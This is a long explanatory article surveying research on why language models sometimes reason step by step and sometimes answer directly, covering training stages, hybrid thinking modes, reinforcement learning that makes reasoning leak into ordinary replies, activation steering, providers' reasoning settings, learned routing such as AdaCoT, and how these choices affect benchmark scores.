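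Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, studied what such models do when a prompt tries to make them skip their thinking, for example by supplying a trace that says the thinking is already finished. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes three responses to such prompts: some replies go straight to the answer, some resume the thinking and close it with a second end marker, and some resume it without any marker. Zhu and colleagues found that the direct replies were shorter but less accurate, while the replies that resumed thinking kept their accuracy and still saved some length. The drop in accuracy suggests that the models sometimes skipped thinking they needed.

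In the most direct test on a reasoning model, problem difficulty had no clear effect on how often the model skipped its thinking. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, placed an ellipsis just after the marker that opens the reasoning trace. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters then skipped its thinking on some questions and reasoned in full on others. On MATH, its average reply shrank from 5,622 tokens to 4,194, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.2%. The researchers sorted the MATH-500 problems into eight levels according to how often the model solved them with its standard prompt. The share of replies without thinking showed no clear trend across the levels, either with the ellipsis or with other prompt designs.

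This does not rule out the weak effect that Ariel and colleagues measured, since a multiplier of 1.11 would be hard to see in one model's results on eight groups of problems. The ellipsis is also an unusual prompt, and it shortened the replies of a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model by only about 4% on MATH. But the smaller model could evidently answer with or without thinking, and the difficulty of the problem had little visible influence on which it did.

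## How training makes a model reason or answer directly

If the difficulty of a question explains so little of whether a model reasons, training probably explains much of it. Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to questions and requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

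### Reasoning in models that have only had pretraining

A base model, which has completed only pretraining, usually answers a reasoning question directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) found that base models could often write a correct worked solution too, but gave its first word a lower probability than the first word of a direct answer.

At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate response from each of the ten most likely first tokens, then decoded the rest greedily. The prompt contained only the question, between "Q:" and "A:".

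In their example, a child has 3 apples, the child's father has 2 more than that, and the question is how many they have together. The correct answer is 8.

| Rank | First token | Rest of the reply | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Gives the number of apples | 5 |
| 2 | I | Works out that the father has 5, then adds 3 and 5 | 8 |
| 3 | We | States a total | 5 |
| 4 | You | Works out that the father has 5, then adds 3 and 5 | 8 |
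| 5 | The | States the answer | 5 |

A reply that starts with "5" gives its answer immediately, while one that starts with "I" tends to restate the facts and then do the calculation.

Choosing the most common answer would not help here, because three of these five replies are wrong. Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in its final answer. For each token of the answer, they took the probability of the most likely token (p₁) minus that of the runner-up (p₂), and averaged the differences:

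Δ = average of (p₁ − p₂) over the tokens of the answer

In one GSM8K problem, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that, and the task is to find the price of 16 glasses. The greedy reply was $60, with a Δ of 0.029. A worked solution that began with the tenth-ranked token reached the correct answer, $64, with a Δ of 0.994. When Wang and Zhou checked 100 GSM8K questions by hand, 88% of the most confident replies contained reasoning.

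Choosing replies this way raised the GSM8K accuracy of the largest PaLM-2 base model from 34.8% to 63.2%, without worked examples or a request to reason. The instruction-tuned version of the same size scored 67.8% with greedy decoding. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Ordinary random sampling did not help Mistral, because the first token sampled nearly always began a direct answer.

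These figures show what base models can write, but are weak evidence of how often they reason by default. The models found correct solutions mainly to problems that took one or two steps, and began to struggle at three or more.

Wang and Zhou suggest that base models answer directly because most questions in their pretraining text are simple, but they did not test this. *Front-Loading Reasoning*, a 2025 study, varied the pretraining data and found that the model whose pretraining included reasoning data gained the most accuracy from heavy fine-tuning afterwards. Pretraining therefore seems to affect how much a model can later learn from worked solutions, though this result is about accuracy, not how often the model reasons unprompted.

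### Worked solutions in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can move the first tokens that lead to step-by-step reasoning to the top of a model's ranking. When Wang and Zhou applied their method to an instruction-tuned PaLM-2 model, trying lower-ranked first tokens made less difference than it had for the base models. They infer that most of the replies with reasoning now began with one of the few top-ranked tokens. The tuning data contained many worked solutions, which would explain the change.

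The tuned Mistral 7B scored 31.2% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, about three times the base model's score. It still answered some questions directly, and choosing among ten first tokens raised its score to 38.2%. This evidence is indirect because tuning can improve a model in other ways, and Wang and Zhou did not count how many of the default replies contained reasoning.

Other researchers had added worked solutions on purpose. *The CoT Collection* (2023) added 1.84 million of them, covering 1,060 tasks, to a training set that had included reasoning for only nine tasks. After training on the new data, Flan-T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters gained 4.3 and 2.6 points, respectively, on BIG-Bench Hard with no examples in the prompt. A survey of later work, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports that models fine-tuned without written reasoning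 lose substantial accuracy or generalise poorly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of training data. Training sets for questions about images consist mostly of short answers. For example, an annotator who counts the foods in a bar chart writes "14" without listing the bars. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could learn the reasoning from the answer alone.

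In one study, researchers had GPT-4o write out reasoning for questions from nine datasets and kept the 193,000 cases in which it reached the known answer. They then fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on short answers, worked solutions or both. They trained a control copy on only a small set of examples that taught it the two formats. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

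| Training data | Prompt asks for a short answer | Prompt asks for reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| Short answers | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Worked solutions | 69.7% | 73.2% |
| Both | 72.8% | 74.4% |

Training on short answers improved short answers by 5.6 points but reasoned answers by only 2.9. The difference was larger on tasks that involve calculation. When the prompt asked for reasoning, short-answer training raised accuracy on ChartQA from 71.2% to 71.8%, while training with worked solutions raised it to 82.2%. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, short-answer training lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 38.6%, while training with worked solutions raised it to 49.2%. Some of the MathVista gain may come from 16,000 extra mathematics examples, which were included only in the training mixes with worked solutions.

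Other studies often find that written steps hurt multimodal models, and a shortage of worked solutions in the training data may explain some of those losses. The control copy lost 2.8 points when it reasoned first, but the copy trained on worked solutions gained 3.5. However, even the copy trained on both kinds of data did better with short answers on two benchmarks about reading text in images and one about science diagrams.

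The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer questions about images without learning to reason about them in writing. It cannot show which kind of reply the models would have written by default, because every prompt specified the kind.

### Two modes in one model

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues tested how changing the training replies affected what a model wrote. They fine-tuned three copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. The first learned from long reasoning traces by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the second from ordinary solutions in a public collection of mathematics problems. The third, a hybrid, learned from a mixture of the two, with a marker in the prompt indicating which kind of reply to give. The table shows their results on MATH-500.

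| Training data | Reasoning mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Words like "wait", all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solutions | – | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Long traces | – | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Mixture | Off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Mixture | On | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that training examples set a model's default, because the copies started out identical and one ended up writing ten times as much as the other. Even the copy that wrote less may have reasoned step by step, since 430 tokens leave plenty of room for working.

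With its reasoning mode on, the hybrid was much like the model trained only on long traces. Reasoning carried over even with the mode off, when the hybrid wrote nearly seven times as much as the model trained without such traces and scored 24 points higher. The carryover was much smaller on AIME24, where the hybrid averaged 854 tokens with the mode off and used only one marker word across all its replies. The study does not explain this difference.

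Wang and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the leak, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. More data helped, and with 140,000 examples, Qwen's replies on MATH-500 with thinking mode off shrank to 776 tokens, compared with 609 for their baseline. Replies also became shorter when the examples for the two modes came from different questions, and when the share of examples without thinking rose moderately. Neither change affected accuracy much.

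The order of training mattered too. In two-phase training, the model learns first from long reasoning traces alone, then from the mixture. With 20,000 examples, this cut the average reply with reasoning mode off from 2,214 tokens to 870 on MATH-500, and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME24. Qwen3's developers trained their models in the same order.

Wang and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the two kinds of example interfere with each other. In this explanation, the long traces dominate training when the model sees both kinds at once, so it learns the concise style poorly. If the model first learns to reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to reason.

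Their final recipe combines two-phase training with 140,000 examples. It uses the same questions for both modes despite their finding about pairing, because getting two examples from each question allows a larger training set. The table compares it with shuffled training on 80,000 examples, with the reasoning mode off. MMLU-STEM consists of the science and mathematics questions in MMLU.

| Benchmark | Measure | Shuffled, 80,000 examples | Two-phase, 140,000 examples |
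|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Average tokens | 1,086 | 586 |
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| MMLU-STEM | Average tokens | 2,014 | 957 |
| MMLU-STEM | Accuracy | 81.0% | 60.6% |

With the mode off, accuracy held on MATH-500 but fell by 20 points on MMLU-STEM, even though Wang and colleagues describe the recipe as maintaining accuracy. The leaked reasoning had probably accounted for many of those points, so a developer who suppresses it may also lose accuracy.

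Much of the same group later changed the network itself. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode, but a shared attention part. The marker in the prompt determines which feed-forward part the model uses for the whole reply.

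The researchers trained this design and an ordinary network on the same 54,000 examples, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With the reasoning mode off, the split network wrote 4,101 tokens per AIME24 problem, compared with 8,665 for the ordinary one, and was more accurate (44.7% against 35.3%). Marker words fell from 6.0 per reply to 0.35. The design removed most of the hesitation, but a 4,101-token reply is still far from a direct answer, so the model was evidently still writing out its working.

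A model's product label can be a poor guide to whether it reasons step by step. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's developers released it as a non-thinking model, yet it averaged 9,932 tokens per AIME24 problem before any of this training. As in the group's earlier study, some of that reasoning may have come from instructions in the prompt. By contrast, Ariel and colleagues mention decision models, which score a fixed set of options in a single pass and return no text, so they cannot write out steps under any prompt.

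### Reinforcement learning with the reasoning mode off

Reinforcement learning can make a model reason more even without examples of reasoning to imitate. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with the reasoning mode off. For each question, a model wrote five replies, each after the empty think block. A program rewarded replies with correct final answers, regardless of their length or style.

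The table shows how Qwen3-8B changed on 90 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024. The length and word count for the thinking mode are ranges across all three model sizes.

| | Before training, mode off | After training, mode off | Before training, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Average tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words and phrases like "wait" per reply | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |

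The researchers also measured the probability the original model assigned to each reply, first as the content of a think block and then as an ordinary reply. In 94% of comparisons, a reply from the trained model looked more like thinking than a reply from the original model with the mode off.

Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage. They argue that the model mostly regained access to reasoning it could already do in its other mode. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because training might have taught the model new methods that look like its old thinking, so they tested the idea by changing the network's weights, internal activity and attention.

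Training changes a network's weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. Without further training, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the change by a number c and ran the model with weights W₀ + cΔW. If the change points towards the thinking mode, a larger c should move the model further towards it.

At c = 3, accuracy reached 72%, just below the 74% in thinking mode. The 72% is slightly inflated because the researchers tried several values of c on the same 90 problems. At larger values, accuracy fell and many replies reached the length limit. About half of the replies at c = 3 also contained the marker that closes a think block, although the template had already closed the block and no reply had opened another. The marker appeared about nine-tenths of the way through the text, as it does in thinking mode. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 replies with thinking mode off. This difference is hard to explain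 unless the training had pushed the model towards thinking mode.

### Undoing the change inside the network

The most direct test examines the model's internal activity. As a model processes a token, each layer represents it as a vector of thousands of numbers. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same text twice, once as thinking and once as an ordinary reply, and compared the vectors. At each layer, they picked eight directions that captured the main differences between the two readings and together form an 8-dimensional subspace.

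They then had the trained model write replies while the original model processed the same text. At every token, they replaced the trained model's values along those eight directions with the original model's values and left everything else unchanged. They also did the reverse, and repeated the first test with two other sets of eight directions, one that captured the largest general variation in the vectors and one that was random.

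| Model writing the reply | Values replaced | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 18.9% | 2,700 |
| Trained | None | 41.1% | 7,000 |
| Trained | Thinking directions | 24.4% | 4,200 |
| Trained | Directions of largest variation | 36.1% | 6,200 |
| Trained | Random directions | 41.7% | 6,900 |
| Original | Thinking directions, from the trained model | 30.0% | 4,500 |

Training added 22.2 points in this sample. Replacing the values along the thinking directions removed 16.7 of them, or 75%. Giving the original model the trained model's values along these directions produced half of the gain. The sample is small, with 180 replies per result, so the 16.7 points amount to 30 correct answers. But the researchers chose the number of directions and the layers before they saw any AIME results, and the loss was more than three times as large as when they replaced the values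 along the directions of largest variation.

The third test looked at attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Most heads in Qwen3 attend very little to the empty think block. When Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original 8B model's internal activity moved 78% of the way to its thinking mode. Blocking a random 5% of heads moved it only 3% of the way. Much of the change from reinforcement learning passed through the same few heads, so the training seems to have made the empty block less effective at turning off thinking.

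Leakage probably does not account for the whole gain. The researchers also added a fixed vector to the original model's activity, pointing from its ordinary activity towards its thinking activity. With the vector at half strength, the original model used words like "wait" about as often as the trained model but solved only 29% of the problems, compared with 43%, so the trained model had gained more than a habit of second-guessing itself. At full strength, the vector raised accuracy to 60% without any training, which suggests that the original model already had much of the ability. Liu and Honavar's experiment also suggests this, because shifting a model's internal activity worked about as well as further training.

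### Why rewarding correct answers favours reasoning

The reward in this training depended only on the final answer, so it needs explaining why the replies came to look more like thinking. Zhu and colleagues found a possible reason in the training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each reply with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

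A positive advantage makes similar replies more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose one of five replies is correct. The correct reply scores +1 and the others −1, so the average is −0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.89. The correct reply's advantage is then 1.6 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.79. If four of the five are correct, each correct reply has an advantage of only about 0.45.

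| Correct replies out of five | Advantage of each correct reply | Advantage of each wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 |

The method therefore pushes hardest towards a rare correct reply to a hard question. To examine such replies, the researchers had the original 8B model write 20 replies to each of 256 training questions and sorted them into groups of five. When a group had only one correct reply, that reply looked more like thinking than a randomly chosen reply 57.8% of the time, compared with 40.5% for correct replies in groups with four correct answers.

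Among replies to the same question, correct ones also looked more like thinking than wrong ones in every kind of group, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points on the same measure. Hard questions may call for more thinking-like text, but that can't explain a difference within a single question. The difference is small, but training can act on it repeatedly. It reinforces the whole of a correct reply, including any checking and second thoughts before the answer.

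Zhu and colleagues confirmed the direction of this push with a single training step, which moved the model 0.0075 of the way from the ordinary mode to the thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages among the replies in each group, the model moved 0.0022 of that distance in the opposite direction, so the effect depended on which replies the method rewarded. One step cannot reproduce a whole training run, and the researchers describe the mechanism as possible but unproven.

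If they are right, a developer can make a model reason more in its ordinary replies without intending to. Rewarding correct answers to hard questions would be enough, provided the model can already reason and the reward doesn't favour short replies.

### Steering a direct answer

A model's internal state just before it generates its first token can also determine whether it writes out steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed that state in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested both models on GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

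For each question, the researchers first had the model reason step by step and saved its internal vector at every token. They then asked the same question with an instruction to give only the answer. Just before the model began that reply, they swapped in one of the saved vectors and checked whether the answer was correct. On average, 17% of Llama's vectors and 28% of Qwen's produced the correct answer.

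They subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful vectors from the average of the successful ones, which gave one direction for each question. They then turned the direct prompt's vector once to point in that direction and let the model write. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks, with the average number of tokens per reply in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Direct prompt, steered |
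|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% (1) | 69% (197) | 85% (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% (1) | 77% (245) | 86% (19) |

The researchers needed the correct answer to decide which vectors counted as successful, and they tested each direction on the question it came from, so these scores do not show that the models could have answered as well unaided. On a yes-or-no question, the direction may do little more than push the model towards the correct option. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was no better than with the direct prompt. An attempt to predict the right direction from the direct prompt alone also failed.

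The length of the replies is more informative about unprompted reasoning. The steered models wrote only a few tokens on tasks where they could read the answer off the question. On GSM8K, Llama averaged 39 tokens and Qwen 52, including short calculations. In one case, Llama answered 121 to the direct prompt, but after steering it wrote out that $21 plus $50 makes $71. A single change to one vector was enough to make the models write out working that the prompt had forbidden. Wang and Zhou got a similar effect by changing the first token. In both experiments, the start of the reply largely determined whether reasoning followed.

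### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and most tested mathematics. The effects may differ in larger models. After reinforcement learning, the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B had moved 21% of the way towards its thinking mode, compared with 40% for the 4B model and 56% for the 8B model. The shift might be larger still in bigger models, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

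The differences between commercial models are harder still to explain, because their developers have mostly not published the example replies they used in training or what they rewarded. Claude models may write more than GPT models when asked for only the answer because their training included more worked solutions, because reinforcement learning favoured longer replies, or for some other reason. Finding out which explanation is right would require comparing two versions of the same large model that differ in a single stage of training, and only the developers of commercial models can make such versions of them.

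## What providers' settings and instructions decide

Training only partly explains why a commercial model reasons step by step or answers directly. The company that serves the model sets how much it reasons by default, decides whether customers can change that, and may add instructions that users never see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe many of these choices in their guides for developers who use an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model.

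### Defaults and off switches

Ariel and colleagues report that developers can no longer turn off reasoning in current flagship models. OpenAI and Anthropic confirm this in their guides, but the evidence for Google is less direct.

OpenAI lets developers set a model's reasoning effort on a scale that can run from "none" to "max". As of 22 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol rejected requests that set it to "none". Anthropic calls its reasoning mode "thinking". According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also rejected requests to turn it off as of 25 November.

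In June, Google's *Gemini thinking* said developers could not turn off thinking in Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on 13 October, Google made a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, generally available. For Gemini 4, the evidence is the statement Ariel and colleagues made after that release.

The table gives the settings for the flagships and some cheaper models. A dash marks an unconfirmed value.

| Model | Default effort | Available levels | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
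|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Include low and medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium | None, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Low, medium, high | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Medium | Minimal, low, medium, high | Not completely |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | Minimal, low, medium, high | Not completely |

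Anthropic's settings also changed from one generation to the next:

| Model | If the request does not mention thinking | If the request turns thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Off | Off |
| Opus 5 | On | Off, but only at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5 | On | Error |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | Off |
| Sonnet 5 | On | Off |
| Sonnet 5.5 | On | Error |

A developer who switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without changing the rest of the request would have turned thinking on unintentionally. Sonnet 5.5 doesn't support the usual setting for turning thinking off, but another setting removes the thinking before a reply.

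These defaults help explain why Claude models wrote far more than Gemini models in the *Omanic* comparison when asked for only the answer. Thinking is off by default in Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so if the researchers kept the defaults, those models' long replies were ordinary text. Gemini 3 Flash thinks at high effort by default, which makes hidden reasoning a more likely explanation for its short replies. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which thinks by default, and 2.5 Flash-Lite, which does not, wrote equally short replies.

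### What "on" and "off" leave open

Even with reasoning on, a model may not reason about every question. Under Anthropic's current default, called adaptive thinking, the model may skip thinking when a request is simple. The effort level affects how often and how deeply it thinks. OpenAI's models also use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks, and Google's adjust their thinking to the complexity of the request.

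Software can also turn thinking off without the developer noticing. A Claude model that uses tools, such as a weather service, may pause several times during one reply to wait for results. If the developer changes the thinking setting during such a pause, Anthropic's API runs that request without thinking and returns no error.

Turning thinking off doesn't guarantee a direct answer either, because models can still write out their working in the ordinary reply. It can also affect tool use. Anthropic reports that with thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, and Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also asked for output in JSON, a structured data format.

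An evaluator therefore has to check each reply for signs of reasoning. The reasoning text is often missing, because OpenAI does not return it and recent Claude models return an empty thinking block by default. Developers who ask Anthropic for the text get a summary written by a different model. But OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens, and a Claude reply includes a thinking block only if the model thought.

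The methods for getting a direct answer are also hard to use with these models. Anthropic rejects prefilled replies for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so an evaluator cannot start the answer for them. A tight length limit can fail because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards it. If the reasoning reaches the limit, the customer pays for a reply with no visible text. OpenAI suggests that developers start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, while Ariel and colleagues allow 16 for a forced answer.

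A prompt that asks for written steps risks a refusal, because Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply. An evaluator who compares direct answers with chain-of-thought should check that such refusals have not lowered the chain-of-thought score.

### Deciding question by question

Google advises developers that they can turn thinking off for a question like "Where was DeepMind founded?" but should set it to its maximum for a hard competition problem. A product that receives both kinds of question needs some way to choose the setting for each.

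A provider can use a router, a separate program that sends each question to either a reasoning model or a faster one that answers directly. A user may then see steps for one question and only an answer for the next, even though neither model's behaviour has changed. Alternatively, the provider can train a single model to choose whether to reason or answer directly.

*AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained a model in the second way. ByteDance first had another model label training questions by whether reasoning was likely to help, using written principles about complexity, depth and subject. It labelled about 67% of the questions in the first training stage as needing reasoning. The example replies to these questions contained a full reasoning trace, and the replies to the rest began with an empty think block, as in Qwen3's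 training.

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the choice with this reward:

reward = quality − α₁ × (skipped needed reasoning) − α₂ × (reasoned without need) − γ × (broke the format)

Each bracket is 1 if the reply made that mistake and 0 if it didn't. The researchers set γ to 1 and trained four versions with different values of α₁ and α₂.

A simple calculation shows how these penalties should work. Suppose that, judging from the question, there is a probability p that it needs reasoning, and that the quality of the reply is the same either way. Skipping the reasoning then costs α₁p on average, and reasoning costs α₂(1 − p). Reasoning is the better choice when

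p > α₂ ÷ (α₁ + α₂)

In version 1, the penalties are α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.3, so the model should reason only if p is above 0.75. Version 4 swaps them, which lowers the threshold to 0.25.

The table compares these thresholds with how often each version reasoned. The benchmark column averages the rates on 15 public benchmarks. The everyday column covers 1,000 typical user prompts, half of which needed reasoning according to labels that people had checked. Each rate in that column is 0.5 × recall ÷ precision, using the recall and precision that Lou and colleagues report. Recall is the share of prompts needing reasoning that got it, and precision is the share of reasoned replies that needed it.

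| Version | α₁ | α₂ | Threshold | Reasoned on benchmarks | Reasoned on everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 43.1% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 53.3% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 65.4% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 67.7% | 19% |

On the benchmarks, the rate of reasoning rises as the threshold falls, but this pattern does not hold on everyday prompts. Version 4 has the strongest incentive to reason, yet on everyday prompts it reasoned less than half as often as version 2 and did not reason on 63% of those that needed it. A developer who tuned the penalties only on benchmarks could badly misjudge how the model would behave with ordinary users.

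### Where the learned choice works

Version 2 had the best balance on everyday prompts. The next table compares it with two other ByteDance models, one trained never to use a reasoning trace and the other to always use one. KOR-Bench tests whether a model can apply unfamiliar rules, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Score, never reasons | Score, version 2 | Score, always reasons | How often version 2 reasoned |
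|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 27.6 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 83.9% |
| MATH | 88.7 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 52.8% |
| KOR-Bench | 42.1 | 52.1 | 62.8 | 45.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.1 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 27.3% |
| SimpleQA | 10.3 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 0.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 47.7 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 53.3% |

The model chose well on two benchmarks. It always reasoned about AIME problems and never about SimpleQA questions, where reasoning would have added little. It chose less well on KOR-Bench, where it skipped reasoning on more than half of the questions and scored almost 11 points below the model that always reasoned.

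These rates count only reasoning traces, so they miss any steps a model writes out in its ordinary reply. The model that "never reasons" solved 88.7% of the MATH problems, which would be surprising if it had given only answers. It probably wrote out its steps after the empty think block, as Qwen3 models do.

The model's learned choice of when to reason was also easily disrupted. During an early stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, where reasoning nearly always helps, the model began to reason about almost everything. Its choice on the everyday prompts was then right only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

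The researchers fixed this by excluding one token from the training signal during the mathematics stage. That token, the first after the marker that opens the think block, determines whether the block stays empty. The model could still learn to reason better, but training no longer directly rewarded it for starting to reason. It then chose correctly whether to reason on 81.3% of everyday prompts.

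In another experiment, the model first wrote a sentence about how hard the question was. This raised the accuracy of its choices from 79.5% to 85.8% after the first training stage. It also made the model follow requests like "give a direct answer", though not reliably. ByteDance did not adopt the method because the extra sentence would have added tokens to every reply, including the many that needed no reasoning.

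### How often reasoning runs in practice

Providers have published little about how often their models reason for real users. Lou and colleagues measured this directly on a test set that reflects ByteDance's unfiltered user traffic. Version 2 used a reasoning trace for 3.18% of requests from mobile devices and 12.5% of those from PCs. Its average reply was 117 tokens on mobile and 405 on PCs, compared with 377 and 1,376 for the model that always reasoned.

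The same model therefore reasoned on 3% of mobile requests, about half of the hand-checked everyday prompts and all of the AIME problems. Its rate on mathematics benchmarks would give a very poor idea of how often its users see it reason. The traffic figures come from one company in May 2025, and its users may ask different questions from users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell models that adjust their reasoning to each request, but there appear to be no comparable public figures for how often these models skip reasoning. The providers' guides therefore don't show whether a current flagship model skips it on 1% of requests or on most of them.

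### Instructions that users cannot see

A system prompt can override a model's usual choice, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instruction to reason step by step may have done. In ByteDance's experiments, Lou and colleagues trained their models to follow system prompts that told them either always or never to reason, and the models lost reward for disobeying. When told always to reason, all four versions used a reasoning trace on every benchmark question. Version 1's rate rose from 43.1% to 100%, and its average score rose from 59.7 to 64.8, with no change to its weights. Models without this training may comply less often.

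Some models have a setting in the system prompt that turns step-by-step reasoning on or off. In *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked how to stop the model from thinking for over a minute about simple questions. A reply explained that a marker at the start of the system prompt usually turns thinking on. Removing the marker should turn it off, though another user with the same problem doubted that it did. Slow replies can have other causes, so the thread doesn't show that removing the marker doesn't work.

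Hidden instructions and default settings can also combine. Suppose a user types "42 + 79" into a chat app built on Opus 4.8. The app may add a system prompt asking for careful working and also turn on adaptive thinking. A researcher who sends only "42 + 79" through the API gets no added instruction and no thinking, because thinking is off by default in that model. Both use the same weights, but only the researcher's request tests how the model answers when nobody has asked it to reason.

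Providers can also change which model a name refers to. Since 8 October, Google has sent API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A researcher who repeats an old Gemini 3.5 Flash experiment with the same code will now be testing the newer model, which may reason more or less often.

### Models that cannot write out their reasoning

Decision models score a fixed set of answers and write no text, so they can't write out reasoning before answering. If a developer gives one the problem 42 + 79 with the possible answers 111, 121 and 131, it might score them 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02.

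Google's version, which Choi and Yu announced on 11 November 2026 in *Gemini Decisions API* (2026), can evaluate 1,000 questions in one pass. All the questions apply to one shared input of up to 256,000 tokens, which can include text, images, audio, video and PDFs (EconoTimes, *Google's Gemini Decisions API Handles Up to 1,000 Checks Per Request*, 2026). A company could submit a long video once and check it against hundreds of rules without the delay and expense of written reasoning about each one.

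Google describes the scores as calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.9 should be right about 90% of the time. *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026) describes a test by the developer Simon Willison in which Google's model returned scores such as 0.92 and 0.05 for yes-or-no questions about a video. Willison reports that OpenAI's decision model and another called Jev return only 1.0 or 0.0 for such questions. One informal test cannot show whether Google's scores are well calibrated, but graded scores at least let a developer pick out the uncertain cases.

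The design suits questions that a model can answer well without written steps, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. It is likely to do worse on problems that take several steps of calculation, where ordinary models lose much of their accuracy when they answer directly. EconoTimes lists routing among the design's intended uses, so a decision model could read each question and send only the hard ones to a model that reasons.

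## What happens to scores when one model reasons and another does not

Two models can get the same benchmark score even though one answers directly and the other works through many of the questions in writing, as happened when Ariel and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 3 on GSM8K. The accuracies below use content scoring, which accepts a correct answer in any readable format, whereas strict scoring accepts it only in the box the prompt asked for.

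| How the researchers obtained the answer | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested answer | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Forced answer | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Chain-of-thought | 95.1% | 96.8% |

The models tied when the prompt asked for the answer alone, but Llama still wrote long replies to 41% of the questions and Mistral to almost none. When the researchers forced a short answer by starting it for both models and cutting it off, Llama's score fell by 22 points and Mistral's hardly changed. Llama's score fell because its long replies had added 24.4 points when the prompt only asked for a direct answer. Its short replies to that prompt had done slightly worse than forced answers to the same questions.

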